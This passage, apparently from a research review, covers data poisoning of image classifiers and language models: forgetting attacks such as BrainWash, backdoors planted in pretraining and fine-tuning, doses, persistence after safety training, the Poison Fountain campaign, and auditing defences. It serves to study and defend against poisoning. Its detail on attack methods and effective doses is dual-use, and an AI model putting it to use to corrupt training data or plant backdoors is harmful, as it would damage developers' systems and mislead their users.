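With the same method and the same amount of poison, the choice of target changed the damage by a factor of between four and ten. A good target can clearly help an attacker, but it's unclear whether sensitivity made these targets good. Lu and colleagues also corrupted the networks at random. Random changes a tenth the size of the convolutional network's weights reduced its accuracy by 27.13 points, while gradient-guided changes of that size reduced it by only 0.44. When the changes were as large as the weights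 themselves, random ones reduced accuracy by 79.87 points and gradient-guided ones by 86.15. Unlike the ImageNet classifier that Sun, Zhang and colleagues tested, these small networks were easy to damage without knowing which directions were sensitive.

The corrupted weights may therefore have been better targets simply because they were more damaged. Aiming poison at randomly corrupted networks would have helped to settle this, but Lu and colleagues don't report trying it. Their targets also specified every weight in the network, not just the important ones.

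Other evidence favours choosing poisoned data by its effect on the loss. When every poisoned image had to be valid, Engstrom and colleagues' metagradient attack did far more damage than gradient canceling. The older attack in the table may have done poorly because its search was weak.

In *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, He, Xu and colleagues (2023) instead use sensitivity to make poison more reliable across retraining runs. Retraining on the same poisoned data can produce different weights each time, and poison that works with one set of weights may fail with another. Their method finds the small parameter change that would weaken the attack most, then adjusts the poison so that it still works after that change. They report that this improves several existing attacks, including gradient matching.

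The method treats all the parameters together rather than selecting the ones the model depends on most. For attacks on overall accuracy, He and colleagues also build on methods that alter all or most of the training set. If their explanation is right, poison works better when its effect doesn't depend on the exact weights, which would put an attack aimed at a few precisely located parameters at a disadvantage.

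### What a fair test would measure

A fair test would give both approaches the same model, the same amount of poison, the same limits on what a sample may contain, and equal knowledge and computing power. It would also include poison aimed at the same number of randomly chosen parameters. Without that control, damage that comes from steering any set of weights could be mistaken for damage that comes from targeting the important ones. A model trained on the same amount of additional clean text would show how much ordinary training changes the results.

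The researchers would mainly measure how much ability the model loses on ordinary prompts, using perplexity and several groups of benchmarks over repeated runs. They would separately record how far the selected parameters moved, because poisoned data might move them without doing harm, or do harm by changing other parameters. They could then restore the selected parameters to their values in the clean-trained model. If the lost abilities came back, the damage probably depended on those parameters; if not, at least some of it must come from changes to other parameters.

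The difficulty of an attack needs its own measure. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) proposes two for attacks on individual test samples. The first, poisoning distance, is based on a set of altered parameters that would produce the attacker's result, and it can be computed without poisoning anything. The second is a lower bound on the amount of poison needed to reach those parameters. Similar measures for general damage would distinguish the size of a harmful parameter change from the amount of data needed to cause it. For example, a small change to a super weight could be harmful but take a lot of poisoned data to produce.

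## Can fine-tuning data make a model lose what it already knows?

Fine-tuning can accidentally damage a model. Training a network only on a new task can move its weights away from the values that earlier tasks need, and earlier abilities can disappear quickly. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. An attacker who supplies fine-tuning data could try to make this forgetting worse.

In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) demonstrated this forgetting with images of handwritten digits. They made several equally difficult tasks from the same images by shuffling the pixels into a different fixed order for each task. A network that had learned the first task got worse at it while training on the second, and worse again with each further task.

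### Elastic weight consolidation

Their remedy, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty to the loss:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

L_new is the loss on the new task. θᵢ* is the value of parameter i after training on the old task, and Fᵢ is the parameter's Fisher information, which estimates how much the old task depends on that parameter. λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to springs that pull the parameters back towards their old values, with stiffer springs on the parameters that matter more. Once the developer has calculated the Fisher values, they can train the model on the new task without the old data.

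Suppose the earlier model, whose loss has curvatures of 100 and 1, starts with both parameters at 0. The new task's loss is ½(θ − 1)² for each parameter, so it is lowest when both equal 1. The table shows where training ends under different penalties.

| Penalty | First parameter | Second parameter | Rise in old loss | New loss (1 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 50.5 | 0 |
| Equal and weak (1 for both) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 12.6 | 0.25 |
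| Equal and strong (100 for both) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.98 |
| Elastic weight consolidation (100 and 1) | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 |

Penalizing changes to every parameter equally either lets the important parameter drift or prevents the model from learning. Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same problem on the digits, where an equal penalty reduced forgetting but kept the network from learning the second task properly. Elastic weight consolidation let the network learn both tasks. On sets of ten Atari games, a network without it never learned to play more than one game, while a network with it learned several, though not as well as ten separate networks would have.

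### BrainWash

The new data in those experiments was different from the old but not hostile. Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues (2023), in *BrainWash*, tested whether such protection withstands data designed to cause forgetting. Their attacker has the current model and the images for its next task, and can change every pixel of those images within a fixed limit. The attacker has no data from earlier tasks and doesn't know which protective method the developer uses. The aim is to find the changes δ that maximise

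L_old(θ(δ)), where θ(δ) = argmin L_new(θ; x + δ)

Here x is the new images and L_old is the loss on the earlier tasks. This is a bilevel problem, as in other poisoning attacks. The attacker simplifies it by simulating only a little ordinary fine-tuning, without any penalty.

To estimate L_old without old data, the attacker reconstructs substitutes from the model itself. This model inversion searches for images that the model assigns to each old class and that statistically resemble natural images. The substitutes worked about as well as the real images, leading to 28.8 points of forgetting versus 28.2 in one comparison.

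Abbasi and colleagues tried two versions of the attack. The "reckless" attacker tries only to cause forgetting, while the "cautious" attacker also tries to keep the model accurate on the new task, in case the developer checks. They tested both against five protective methods, including elastic weight consolidation, on three image collections split into 10 or 20 tasks. The table gives the results for elastic weight consolidation on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

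| Images for the newest task | Accuracy lost on earlier tasks, in points (limit 0.1) | Accuracy on newest task (limit 0.1) | Accuracy lost on earlier tasks, in points (limit 0.3) | Accuracy on newest task (limit 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5.2 | 68.3% | 5.2 | 68.3% |
| Random noise | 5.1 | 67.0% | 12.2 | 57.5% |
| Cautious attack | 9.5 | 58.8% | 24.7 | 42.2% |
| Reckless attack | 12.6 | 51.0% | 29.1 | 25.5% |

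With the larger limit, each version of the attack caused more forgetting than random noise in 14 of the 15 combinations of method and image collection. Some of that difference may be due to the size of the changes. The random noise was spread evenly within the limit, so its average size was half the limit, while optimised noise tends to be close to the limit.

The attack is also easier to notice than its cautious version suggests. A change of 0.3 is nearly a third of the full brightness range and would usually be easy to see. Accuracy on the newest task fell from 68.3% to 42.2%, which a developer with clean test images would probably notice. But Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* that developers often test on a held-out part of the new data, so the test images are poisoned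 too. In their experiments, which used simpler attacks such as blurring, accuracy on the poisoned test images looked reasonable even though accuracy on clean ones had dropped sharply.

A stronger penalty limits how much a model can change, but it does not reliably stop poison from causing forgetting. Abbasi and colleagues tested a range of values of λ, and the attack increased forgetting at all of them. High values weakened the attack slightly but considerably reduced the model's overall accuracy. Pawlak and colleagues used a method that penalises changes in a model's outputs instead of its weights. When they made the penalty ten times as strong, the damage from poison rose from 3.1 to 7.1 points on earlier tasks and fell from 12.6 to 7.4 points on later ones. Without poison, the stronger penalty also preserves more of the model's performance on earlier tasks, so there is more for poison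 to destroy.

### Why past importance is a weak defence

Elastic weight consolidation scores each parameter separately, so its penalty can underestimate the damage when an attacker moves many parameters at once. Suppose 1,000 parameters all feed one output, and the loss on the old task rises by half the square of the sum of their changes. Each parameter has a curvature of 1 on its own, so none looks important. If every parameter moves by 0.01, the penalty with λ = 1 is 1,000 × ½ × 0.01² = 0.05. If the directions are random, the changes largely cancel and the loss rises by 0.05 on average, matching the penalty. If they all move the same way, their changes sum to 10 and the loss rises by 50.

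The penalty is therefore about right for new data that pushes the parameters in unrelated directions, but wrong by a factor of 1,000 for data that pushes them together. Real networks are less extreme than this example, but Kirkpatrick and colleagues found a similar weakness in their own method. They added noise only to those weights in a game-playing network that, according to the Fisher values, should have had no effect on its performance. The network's score fell as much as it did with noise that the penalty would have treated as tolerable rather than harmless. They concluded that the method is overconfident about which weights are unimportant.

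The importance scores can also be too low for weights that matter individually. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, trace this to the fact that developers usually calculate Fisher information from the correct labels of the training data. For a weight in the last layer that feeds the score of the correct class, the estimate is proportional to (1 − p)², where p is the probability the model gives to that class, so weights get less protection the better the model has learned its training data. At p = 0.99, (1 − p)² is 0.0001, while the corresponding factor in the true curvature, p(1 − p), is about 0.0099, which is 99 times as large.

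Liu and Chang correct for this by reversing the sign of the model's output scores when calculating each weight's importance. They trained an image-and-text model on four tasks in turn, all with clean data. Under the standard method, the model lost 91% of what it had gained on the second task by the time it finished the fourth. With the correction, it lost 27% and learned the new tasks equally well. The corrected method still scores each weight separately, and they did not test it on poisoned data.

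Even with accurate scores, the penalty would not prevent a parameter from changing. Its resistance grows in proportion to how far the parameter has moved, so data with a larger gradient moves the parameter further. Abbasi and colleagues did not measure how much each of these weaknesses contributed to their results.

### Forgetting in language models

Language models seem to forget relatively little when developers fine-tune them with care. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert et al., 2025) compared models before and after further training in almost 30 cases typical of current practice. Because gains on some questions can hide losses on others in an average score, the study counted the questions that a model answered correctly before the training and incorrectly afterwards, adjusting for lucky guesses. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, and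 larger models usually forgot less. Cultural and general knowledge suffered most when developers trained models to follow instructions.

Earlier academic studies often reported severe forgetting, and Harmon and colleagues attribute the difference to a gap between those experiments and how developers train models. But developers try to avoid damage, so we can learn little from the results about what hostile data could do. Some of the forgetting was also a change in how models responded. For example, a model further trained on code might answer a question about US presidents and then continue with code, which made its answer hard to extract. *CapTrack* (2026) notes that most studies of forgetting after fine-tuning concentrate on factual knowledge, so other losses may go unmeasured.

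Poor data can do more harm. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025), Xing, Hong and colleagues continued the pretraining of four language models on about 1.2 million tokens of posts from Twitter/X, then gave them a short course of instruction tuning. On hard science questions that require written reasoning, one 8-billion-parameter Llama model initially scored 77.2%, compared with 72.1% after training on long, unpopular posts and 57.2% after training on short, popular ones. On a test of understanding long documents, its scores were 93.9, 89.7 and 71.0. Later training on clean data restored only part of the lost ability. Nobody had optimised these posts to do harm, so general damage doesn't require carefully crafted poison, at least when most of the data in a training stage is bad.

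Elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to important parameters, can preserve a language model's abilities when the training data is harmless. In *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*, Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025) trained a model with 2 billion parameters on Lithuanian web text. Without the penalty, its benchmark scores dropped significantly. With a suitable penalty, it kept its English abilities on all seven benchmarks and improved on five of them in Lithuanian. The strongest penalties left the model almost unchanged. It kept its mathematical ability only when λ, the strength of the penalty, was above about a million, so a setting that protects one ability may be too weak for another. The researchers calculated parameter importance from a single exam-style benchmark, one of the seven used to test the model.

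Fine-tuning can plant a backdoor in a model without making it forget much. Souly and colleagues tested the general abilities of one 8-billion-parameter Llama model that they had fine-tuned on 1,000 samples, 100 of them poisoned. The model kept most of its reasoning ability, and more of it than a model fine-tuned on 1,000 unpoisoned samples. They suspect the harmless part of the dataset caused the decline.

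Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TextCloak*, do try to make fine-tuning harmful, but they do it to let people publish text that others can read but can't usefully train on. A language model rewrites the text, and a second model trains on the result. The rewriter earns more reward the worse the second model performs on clean examples of the same task, and loses reward if the rewrite changes the text's meaning or makes it unnatural. They report that the method consistently impairs fine-tuning on nine language models, which shows that fluent text can poison training in some way. However, they measure how badly a model learns the new task, not whether it loses abilities it already had.

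The results on images carry over only in part to language models. An attacker who targets the fine-tuning of an openly released language model can have the same knowledge as the attacker in *BrainWash*. Approximating the old data may even be easier, since a language model can write text that resembles its training data. But text has no equivalent of tiny adjustments to pixels. The tasks in *BrainWash* also shared only a style of photograph, whereas almost any readable fine-tuning text uses grammar and common words that a language model already knows. That overlap probably protects basic fluency better than it protects arithmetic or long reasoning, which most fine-tuning text never uses.

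### Replay

A developer can counter forgetting more directly by mixing old data into the new training set, a method known as replay. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, carried out 1,500 fine-tuning runs on 12 kinds of text, using models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters. They found that the loss on pretraining text rises by about

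A · D^β / ((1 + B·p) · N)^α + E

where D is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens, N is the number of parameters and p is the share of pretraining data in the mixture. The other constants depend on the kind of text. Forgetting grows with the amount of new data and shrinks with the size of the model.

As a rule of thumb, Bethune and colleagues say that mixing in 1% pretraining data is enough to prevent forgetting, with almost no harm to performance on the new task. The effect varies with the fine-tuning text, however. By their fitted constants, 1% replay divides the first term by about 2 for Wikipedia articles, 4 for scientific papers and 28 for mathematics problems. Replay helps most when the text is unlike the pretraining data, and such text also causes the most forgetting.

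Many developers who fine-tune an open model can't get its pretraining data. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) show that text generated by the model itself can be used instead to prevent forgetting. When they taught a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, ordinary fine-tuning lowered its scores on science and general-knowledge tests. To prevent this, they had the original model generate text without a prompt, and penalised the fine-tuned model whenever its predictions on that text differed from the original's. This almost eliminated the forgetting. Applying the same penalty on another model's pretraining data worked equally well, but training directly on that data made the forgetting worse.

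Replay also cannot prevent all forgetting when a model has almost no spare capacity, whatever data is used. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 6 million parameters on 17,000 tokens per parameter, which nearly exhausted its capacity. The model could then improve its Spanish only by losing some of its English.

Replay has an advantage over elastic weight consolidation against poison because it measures the old abilities directly. If 1,000 parameters shift together in a harmful direction, the loss on old data rises by their full combined effect, and its gradient pushes them back. Pawlak and colleagues offer some evidence that this works. They split the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five tasks and blurred every image of one class in the third. Under the method that penalises changes in outputs, the blurring lowered final accuracy from 62.3% to 43.8% on the earlier tasks and from 63.9% to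 50.2% on the later ones. When they instead stored 2,000 old images and replayed them during ordinary training, the blurring barely affected either group, though it still reduced accuracy on the poisoned task.

That attacker did not optimise the poison, and the images stored before the attack were guaranteed to be clean, an assumption Pawlak and colleagues call unrealistic. A small amount of replay may do much less against a stronger attacker. If all the new data is poisoned, 1% replay leaves 99 poisoned samples for every clean one. The thresholds that Lu and colleagues calculated for image classifiers were mostly near one, so their theory does not show that a model would be safe at that ratio. Bethune and colleagues used only harmless text, which has no particular tendency to work against old abilities, so their 1% rule does not show how much replay would protect a model from an attack.

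The replayed data must also come from a source the attacker could not alter. Marek and colleagues generate theirs from a copy of the model frozen before the new training begins, so poison in the new data can't affect the replayed data, though poison that entered the model at an earlier stage still could.

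## What has data poisoning done to the general abilities of language models?

In 2025, Souly and colleagues ran what were then the largest experiments on poisoning language models during pretraining. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 to 260 billion tokens. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor that made models of every size output gibberish when triggered, while 100 documents were too few. Halving or doubling the usual amount of clean text for the two smallest sizes made little difference.

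Anthropic, which took part in the research, makes clear in its summary that the gibberish appears only after a trigger. But some later accounts took the result to mean that a few hundred documents can ruin a language model.

Souly and colleagues also tested the general abilities of an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model after giving it a different backdoor, which makes it switch from English to German. On eight standard benchmarks, no score changed by more than one percentage point, and four rose slightly. The model had trained on 995 clean batches after its five poisoned ones, so the clean text may have repaired some minor damage.

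The fine-tuned Llama models lost ability, but the one fine-tuned without poison lost more. On a set of easy science questions, the original model answered 95% correctly, the poisoned model 75%, and the clean fine-tuned model 50%. Some of the decline came from models explaining an answer when the test required a single letter. Each score comes from one model and 100 questions, so the figures are rough.

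### Earlier backdoors and what survived

Two earlier studies had also planted backdoors without harming ordinary performance. Wan and colleagues fine-tuned models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters to follow instructions, using ten datasets of about 500 samples each. They added 20 to 400 poisoned samples, which taught the models to treat any text containing a chosen name as positive. They then tested the models on 13 tasks not used in training, with negative texts that mentioned the name. The models with 3 and 11 billion parameters misjudged nearly all of these texts, while accuracy on ordinary text did not change. Another of their attacks made the models give useless answers, often a single letter, whenever the name appeared. Wan and colleagues studied only the instruction-tuning stage, so their results don't show whether either backdoor would survive further training.

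In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether the effects of poisoned pretraining data persist after a model is trained to be an assistant. They pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poison, then trained them on example conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers. Three attacks used a trigger. One made the model write gibberish, one made it repeat its prompt, which could expose private instructions, and one was meant to make it comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and taught the model false facts and product preferences.

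Every attack except the harmful-request one still measurably affected the finished assistants. Some models answered every prompt with gibberish when the trigger was present, but wrote gibberish no more often than unpoisoned models when it was absent. The gibberish attack still worked when Zhang, Rando and colleagues cut the poison to 0.001% of the tokens, or about a million tokens. The models were trained on only about 5% of the text used in a full training run of that model family, so the figures may not carry over to fully trained models.

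Later training seems to remove a backdoor most reliably when it directly contradicts what the poison taught. Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, overwrote the backdoor that made it comply with them. When Souly and colleagues trained their language-switching model to answer German questions in English, the backdoor almost disappeared. Ordinary assistant training contains nothing about a made-up trigger for gibberish, which may be why that attack lasted. Souly and colleagues say they have not shown that any of their attacks survive realistic assistant training.

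Some backdoors slightly affect ordinary prompts. In one test from *Poison with Style* (2026), a poisoned code-writing model produced vulnerable code for 90.9% of prompts with the trigger. For prompts without it, the rate rose from 3.4% to 5.8%. This increase makes the model slightly less safe to use, but it is not a general loss of programming ability.

### Why a trigger is cheap to teach

Clean data does little to weaken a trigger that it never contains. In the word-weight classifier described earlier, a review affects only the weights of the words it contains, so even a million clean reviews without the trigger leave its weight unchanged. A language model uses the same parameters for many words, so clean text does weaken a backdoor somewhat, which is consistent with the slow fading that Souly and colleagues saw.

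Poisoned examples that contradict clean examples have less effect when there are more of those clean examples. If a model has trained long enough for its predictions to match its data, the probability it gives to a wrong answer in some context equals the share of training examples with that context in which that answer followed. The table uses illustrative numbers to show what effect 250 poisoned examples would have with different amounts of clean data.

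| What the poison contradicts | Clean examples | Probability of the poisoned answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the trigger is made up | 0 | 100% |
| An obscure fact | 20 | 93% |
| A well-covered subject | 10,000 | 2.4% |
| A basic rule of grammar | 100 million | 0.00025% |

Core capabilities belong at the bottom of the table because almost every clean document exercises them. If a share λ of all training text gave wrong continuations in otherwise ordinary contexts, the probability of each right continuation would be multiplied by 1 − λ, and perplexity by 1/(1 − λ). Perplexity would be multiplied by 1.001 if 0.1% of the text were poison, by 1.11 if 10% were, and by 2 if half were. The largest Olmo 3 pretraining run used 5.9 trillion tokens, and even 0.1% of that is 5.9 billion tokens, or about 3.5 million documents of the average length that Souly and colleagues used.

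The damage to real models could be smaller or larger than this calculation suggests. Language models predict each word from everything before it, so a model can learn that gibberish follows gibberish and still write normally elsewhere. Poison that resembles good text is harder to separate. Optimised poison can also do disproportionate damage, as in image classifiers, where poisoning 3% of the training data lowered one network's accuracy by almost 14 points. Attempts to optimise poison for text have so far been much weaker, and the edits in *Infusion* changed a small model's top prediction at only 0.1% of the relevant positions.

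Fine-tuning results suggest that the share of poisoned data matters for broader changes in behaviour. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, a forum post, describes poison that makes a model speak more warmly of a chosen subject. Training on 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean samples worked as well as training on twice as many of each. A stronger test would hold the amount of poison constant and add only clean data, as Souly and colleagues did when they fine-tuned backdoors into models. There, a hundredfold increase in clean data had little effect on how many poisoned samples an attack needed.

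### Harm without a trigger

The untriggered attack by Zhang, Rando and colleagues covered 100 comparisons, such as which of two printer brands is better or which of two rivers is longer. For each one, they checked whether the model gave the promoted answer a higher probability than the alternative. The poisoned assistants consistently favoured the promoted answer, even when it was false. The dose was large, at 100 million tokens, or at least a million per comparison on average. Clean text on most of these questions was probably scarce by comparison.

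Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, repeated the test with three pairs of rival companies. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with poison making up 0.001% to 0.1% of the tokens. The poison clearly shifted the models' preferences, by about the same amount in small and large models, especially at the higher doses. Instruction tuning on clean data then removed most of the shift. About 40% of it remained in the smallest model, while less than 15% remained in models with 709 million parameters or more.

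Larger models were more vulnerable to poisoning in some experiments. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 samples, up to 2% of which were harmful. In most model families, the larger models picked up the bad behaviour faster, but the Gemma 2 family showed the opposite trend. One explanation that fits both studies is that larger models learn more from each sample, poisoned or clean. This could account for the different results because Bowen and colleagues poisoned the last training stage, while Graf and colleagues followed the poison with clean training.

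Two of the three datasets used by Bowen and colleagues had no trigger. One contained helpful answers to dangerous requests, and the other contained answers hostile to one politician. Poisoning 2% of the data was enough to change behaviour in general. This is consistent with the idea that poison must compete with clean data, because the other 98% of these two datasets consisted of passages from books. Few of these passages show an assistant refusing a dangerous request or discussing that politician fairly, so most of the clean data did not compete with the poison.

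The results also suggest that the models kept much of their general ability. An answer raises the score for harmful behaviour only if it is compliant, specific and convincing, so a model that could no longer use language well would have scored low.

The table compares these experiments with the social media study by Xing and colleagues. Its last column gives the change on prompts without a trigger.

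| Study | Bad data | Dose | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Rando and colleagues | False facts and product preferences | 0.1% of pretraining tokens | Bias in the chosen comparisons |
| Graf and colleagues | Preference for one of two companies | 0.001% to 0.1% of pretraining tokens | Bias in the chosen comparisons, mostly gone after instruction tuning |
| Bowen and colleagues | Harmful or politically biased answers | 0.5% to 2% of fine-tuning samples | More harmful or biased answers |
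| Xing and colleagues | Short, popular social media posts | A whole stage of continued pretraining | Score on hard science questions falls from 77.2% to 57.2% |

Only the experiment by Xing and colleagues found a broad loss of ability, and its bad data made up an entire training stage. Training on long, unpopular posts also lowered the score, to 72.1%, so about 5 of the 20 points lost may come from continued training on social media text of any kind. A developer can probably prevent such damage by not filling a whole training stage with text from one poor source. Someone who can add only a small share of a corpus cannot recreate the conditions of this experiment.

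### Poison Fountain

In January 2026, The Register reported on Poison Fountain, a campaign to get website owners to feed corrupted text to the programs that collect training data. Its organisers consider machine intelligence a threat to humanity, and Landymore's article in Futurism quotes them as wanting to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An insider told The Register that the participants work for major US AI companies. The poison described in those early reports was code with logic errors and other bugs.

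The Poison Fountain campaign draws on research showing that a small amount of malicious data can be enough, according to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*. The Backdash's *There reportedly is now a “Poison Fountain”* identifies that research as the Anthropic paper (the 250-document study) and says it shows that a few documents can completely damage a model's performance. That misreads the result, which depends on a trigger. Poison Fountain has no trigger, and its errors contradict a vast amount of working code and accurate text.

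Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined the service's output in *Anti-AI in the Wild*. They collected 2,000 responses in August 2026, by which time the service was generating ordinary prose as well as code. Three researchers checked 322 documents by hand. They found at least one defect in 66.5% of the code documents and 69.6% of the text documents, so roughly a third of the documents had none of the defects they were looking for. More than half of the code documents misused a real programming interface, and nearly as many had broken logic. In the text documents, broken logic was the most common defect, and about 42% stated a made-up fact.

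The variety of the errors probably weakens the poison further. The service writes new material for every request, and 98% of the collected responses were unique. General damage requires many samples that push a model's parameters in the same direction, but mistakes in unrelated programs push in different directions and partly cancel out. The organisers could still do some harm if their material made up a large enough share of the training data, since training on more bad code should make a model more likely to produce it.

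Very little of this material has reached Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the text for openly documented pretraining datasets. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched its six monthly crawls from January to June 2026 and found 14 documents from Poison Fountain. Each crawl contains about 2 billion pages, so this is fewer than one page in 800 million. All 14 came from the developer's own site. The researchers also checked one independent site that served the poison and found no record of it in the archive.

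Two other sites accounted for 550 more documents. Both run "tarpits", which trap data-collecting programs in an endless maze of machine-generated pages. FineWeb, a published pretraining dataset, included one tarpit page from early 2025.

These counts don't cover every route into a model, because AI companies also run their own collection programs and don't publish what those programs fetch or keep. Developers can't rely on standard quality filters to stop the poison, since nearly all of the code passed the public filtering process that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tried. At present, the small amount of material seems to limit the campaign more than filtering does.

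The campaign also seems to depend heavily on its developer, who wrote more than half of the posts in its Reddit group. In 39.5% of the group's threads, participants claimed that the poison works, and in 16.3% they expressed doubt. The news reports on the campaign do not give a measured effect on any model.

### Online groups and false web pages

Other groups have taken up the idea, though poisoning remains a minor part of online opposition to AI. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues identified 3,312 Reddit posts about practical actions against AI, and only 151 of them (4.6%) were about data poisoning. Far more were about altering images so that models cannot learn an artist's style.

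One Reddit group devoted to poisoning had 46,000 followers by August 2026, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Its best-known success was a false story that Donald Trump had died of rabies, which DuckDuckGo's AI-written search summary briefly repeated. Reddit took no action against the group because it regards the posts as obvious satire.

A search assistant finds web pages when a user asks a question and gives them to a language model to summarise. A false page can therefore produce a false answer without changing the model's parameters, and the error goes away once the search engine stops using the page. For this reason, the headline's talk of "lobotomising" AI doesn't fit this case.

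Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* describes a similar incident. A journalist published an invented ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, and leading chatbots repeated it within 24 hours. The chatbots almost certainly found the page through search, because a day is far too short for a company to collect a page, train a model on it and release the result. Schneier, however, presents the incident as poisoned training data.

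Propaganda networks have put much more text into Common Crawl than the anti-AI campaigns have. *Pravda in the pipeline*, by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, searched the archive for pages from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that publish in bulk. It found 37 English-language articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Even if all 40,000 had been in a single crawl of 2 billion pages, they would have made up only 0.002% of it.

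A page's presence in Common Crawl does not mean that a model was trained on it. DFRLab gave the openings of known articles to Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, and checked whether it could continue them. The model completed a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word. It could not reproduce anything from another Russian operation, even though Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of that operation's pages. Most of the Pravda articles are too recent for this model to have trained on, so the test could not show whether they have influenced any model.

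The RT result shows that the model memorised a piece of propaganda, but not that it repeats the article's claims when someone asks about the subject. It also doesn't measure the model's ability to reason or write, which fluent propaganda trains much as other text does. DFRLab expects the network to skew answers about Russian foreign policy, especially in languages with less training data. This is plausible, because a few thousand articles can outnumber the honest ones on a subject that gets little coverage. DFRLab also cites the 250-document study as evidence that a few documents can compromise a model's answers, but doesn't mention that the effect needed a trigger.

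### Production models

There is no public evidence yet that poisoned data has reduced the general abilities of a production model. Such a loss could be hard to detect from outside, because companies change many things between versions and seldom disclose their training data. If a new model were slightly worse at programming, an outsider couldn't tell whether the cause was poisoned data, a different mix of data or a change in later training.

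TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* suggests that specialised models in hospitals, banks and government are more exposed to poisoning than large commercial ones, because they often use narrower datasets and weaker checks. The article gives no measurements, but the reasoning is sound. A narrow dataset contains less clean text, so the same number of poisoned documents makes up a larger share of it.

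Zhang, Rando and colleagues propose that developers deliberately plant harmless backdoors in large pretraining runs, at several doses, and check which ones remain in the finished model. This would give better evidence of how well backdoors survive in production models, but measuring general damage would still require a matching model trained on clean data, which is affordable only at a much smaller scale.

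## Can poisoned samples be found before training?

A developer who removes poisoned samples before training avoids paying for a spoiled training run. Data auditing means checking where training data came from and testing samples for signs of poisoning. It makes sense to run the checks that need little compute on all the data first, then run the more demanding ones on the samples that remain.

### Provenance and fixed snapshots

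Many large datasets are lists of web addresses, and each developer who uses one downloads the content again, sometimes years after the curator checked it. By then someone may have replaced it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) reports this weakness in ten popular image datasets and recommends publishing a cryptographic hash of each item, a short code that changes if the file changes at all. The developer then discards anything that no longer matches its hash. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets adopted the idea.

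Checking hashes takes very little computing but can discard a lot of data, because websites often resize or recompress their images. Carlini and colleagues rechecked 3.3 million images first downloaded in 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. A hash that tolerates small changes would keep more images, but attackers can craft images that pass the check.

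Sites that anyone can edit need a different safeguard, because a snapshot may preserve vandalism that moderators undo soon afterwards. The curator can delay the snapshot's release and apply the moderators' corrections first. Carlini and colleagues estimate that moderators on English Wikipedia reverse about 50% of malicious edits within five minutes and 90% within a day.

Both safeguards require someone trustworthy to have seen or corrected the content. Common Crawl has no moderators and no trusted original to compare with. Records of where each document came from still help, because a developer who finds one bad document can check the others from the same source. All 14 Poison Fountain documents in the archive came from one site, so blocking it would have removed them. Graf and colleagues also suggest comparing successive snapshots of a page and treating newly added text as riskier.

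### Deduplication, quality filters and perplexity

Developers already filter web text heavily to improve its quality. Graf and colleagues tested whether this also removes poison. They inserted short passages into copies of real web pages and ran the pages through the filters used for Olmo 3's data. Rules about length, repetition and symbols kept 28.8% of the pages. Language filters kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of what remained, so 5.5% of the pages passed every filter.

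The same kind of page with its original text survived 7.2% of the time, and the researchers found no significant difference between this rate and the rate for poisoned pages. The filters therefore remove most web pages, whether or not they contain poison. Graf and colleagues estimate that planted text has about a 0.13% chance per page of reaching the final dataset, after allowing for text lost earlier in collection.

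Deduplication, which removes repeated documents, made no difference in that test. It works best against poison made of many copies of the same text, and would do little against Poison Fountain, which generates new material for almost every request.

A perplexity filter runs a small language model over each document and discards text that the model predicts badly. This method is well suited to gibberish. Running a model on a token takes about a third of the computation of training it on that token, so scoring a corpus with a model a hundredth the size of the one being trained adds about 0.3% to the training computation.

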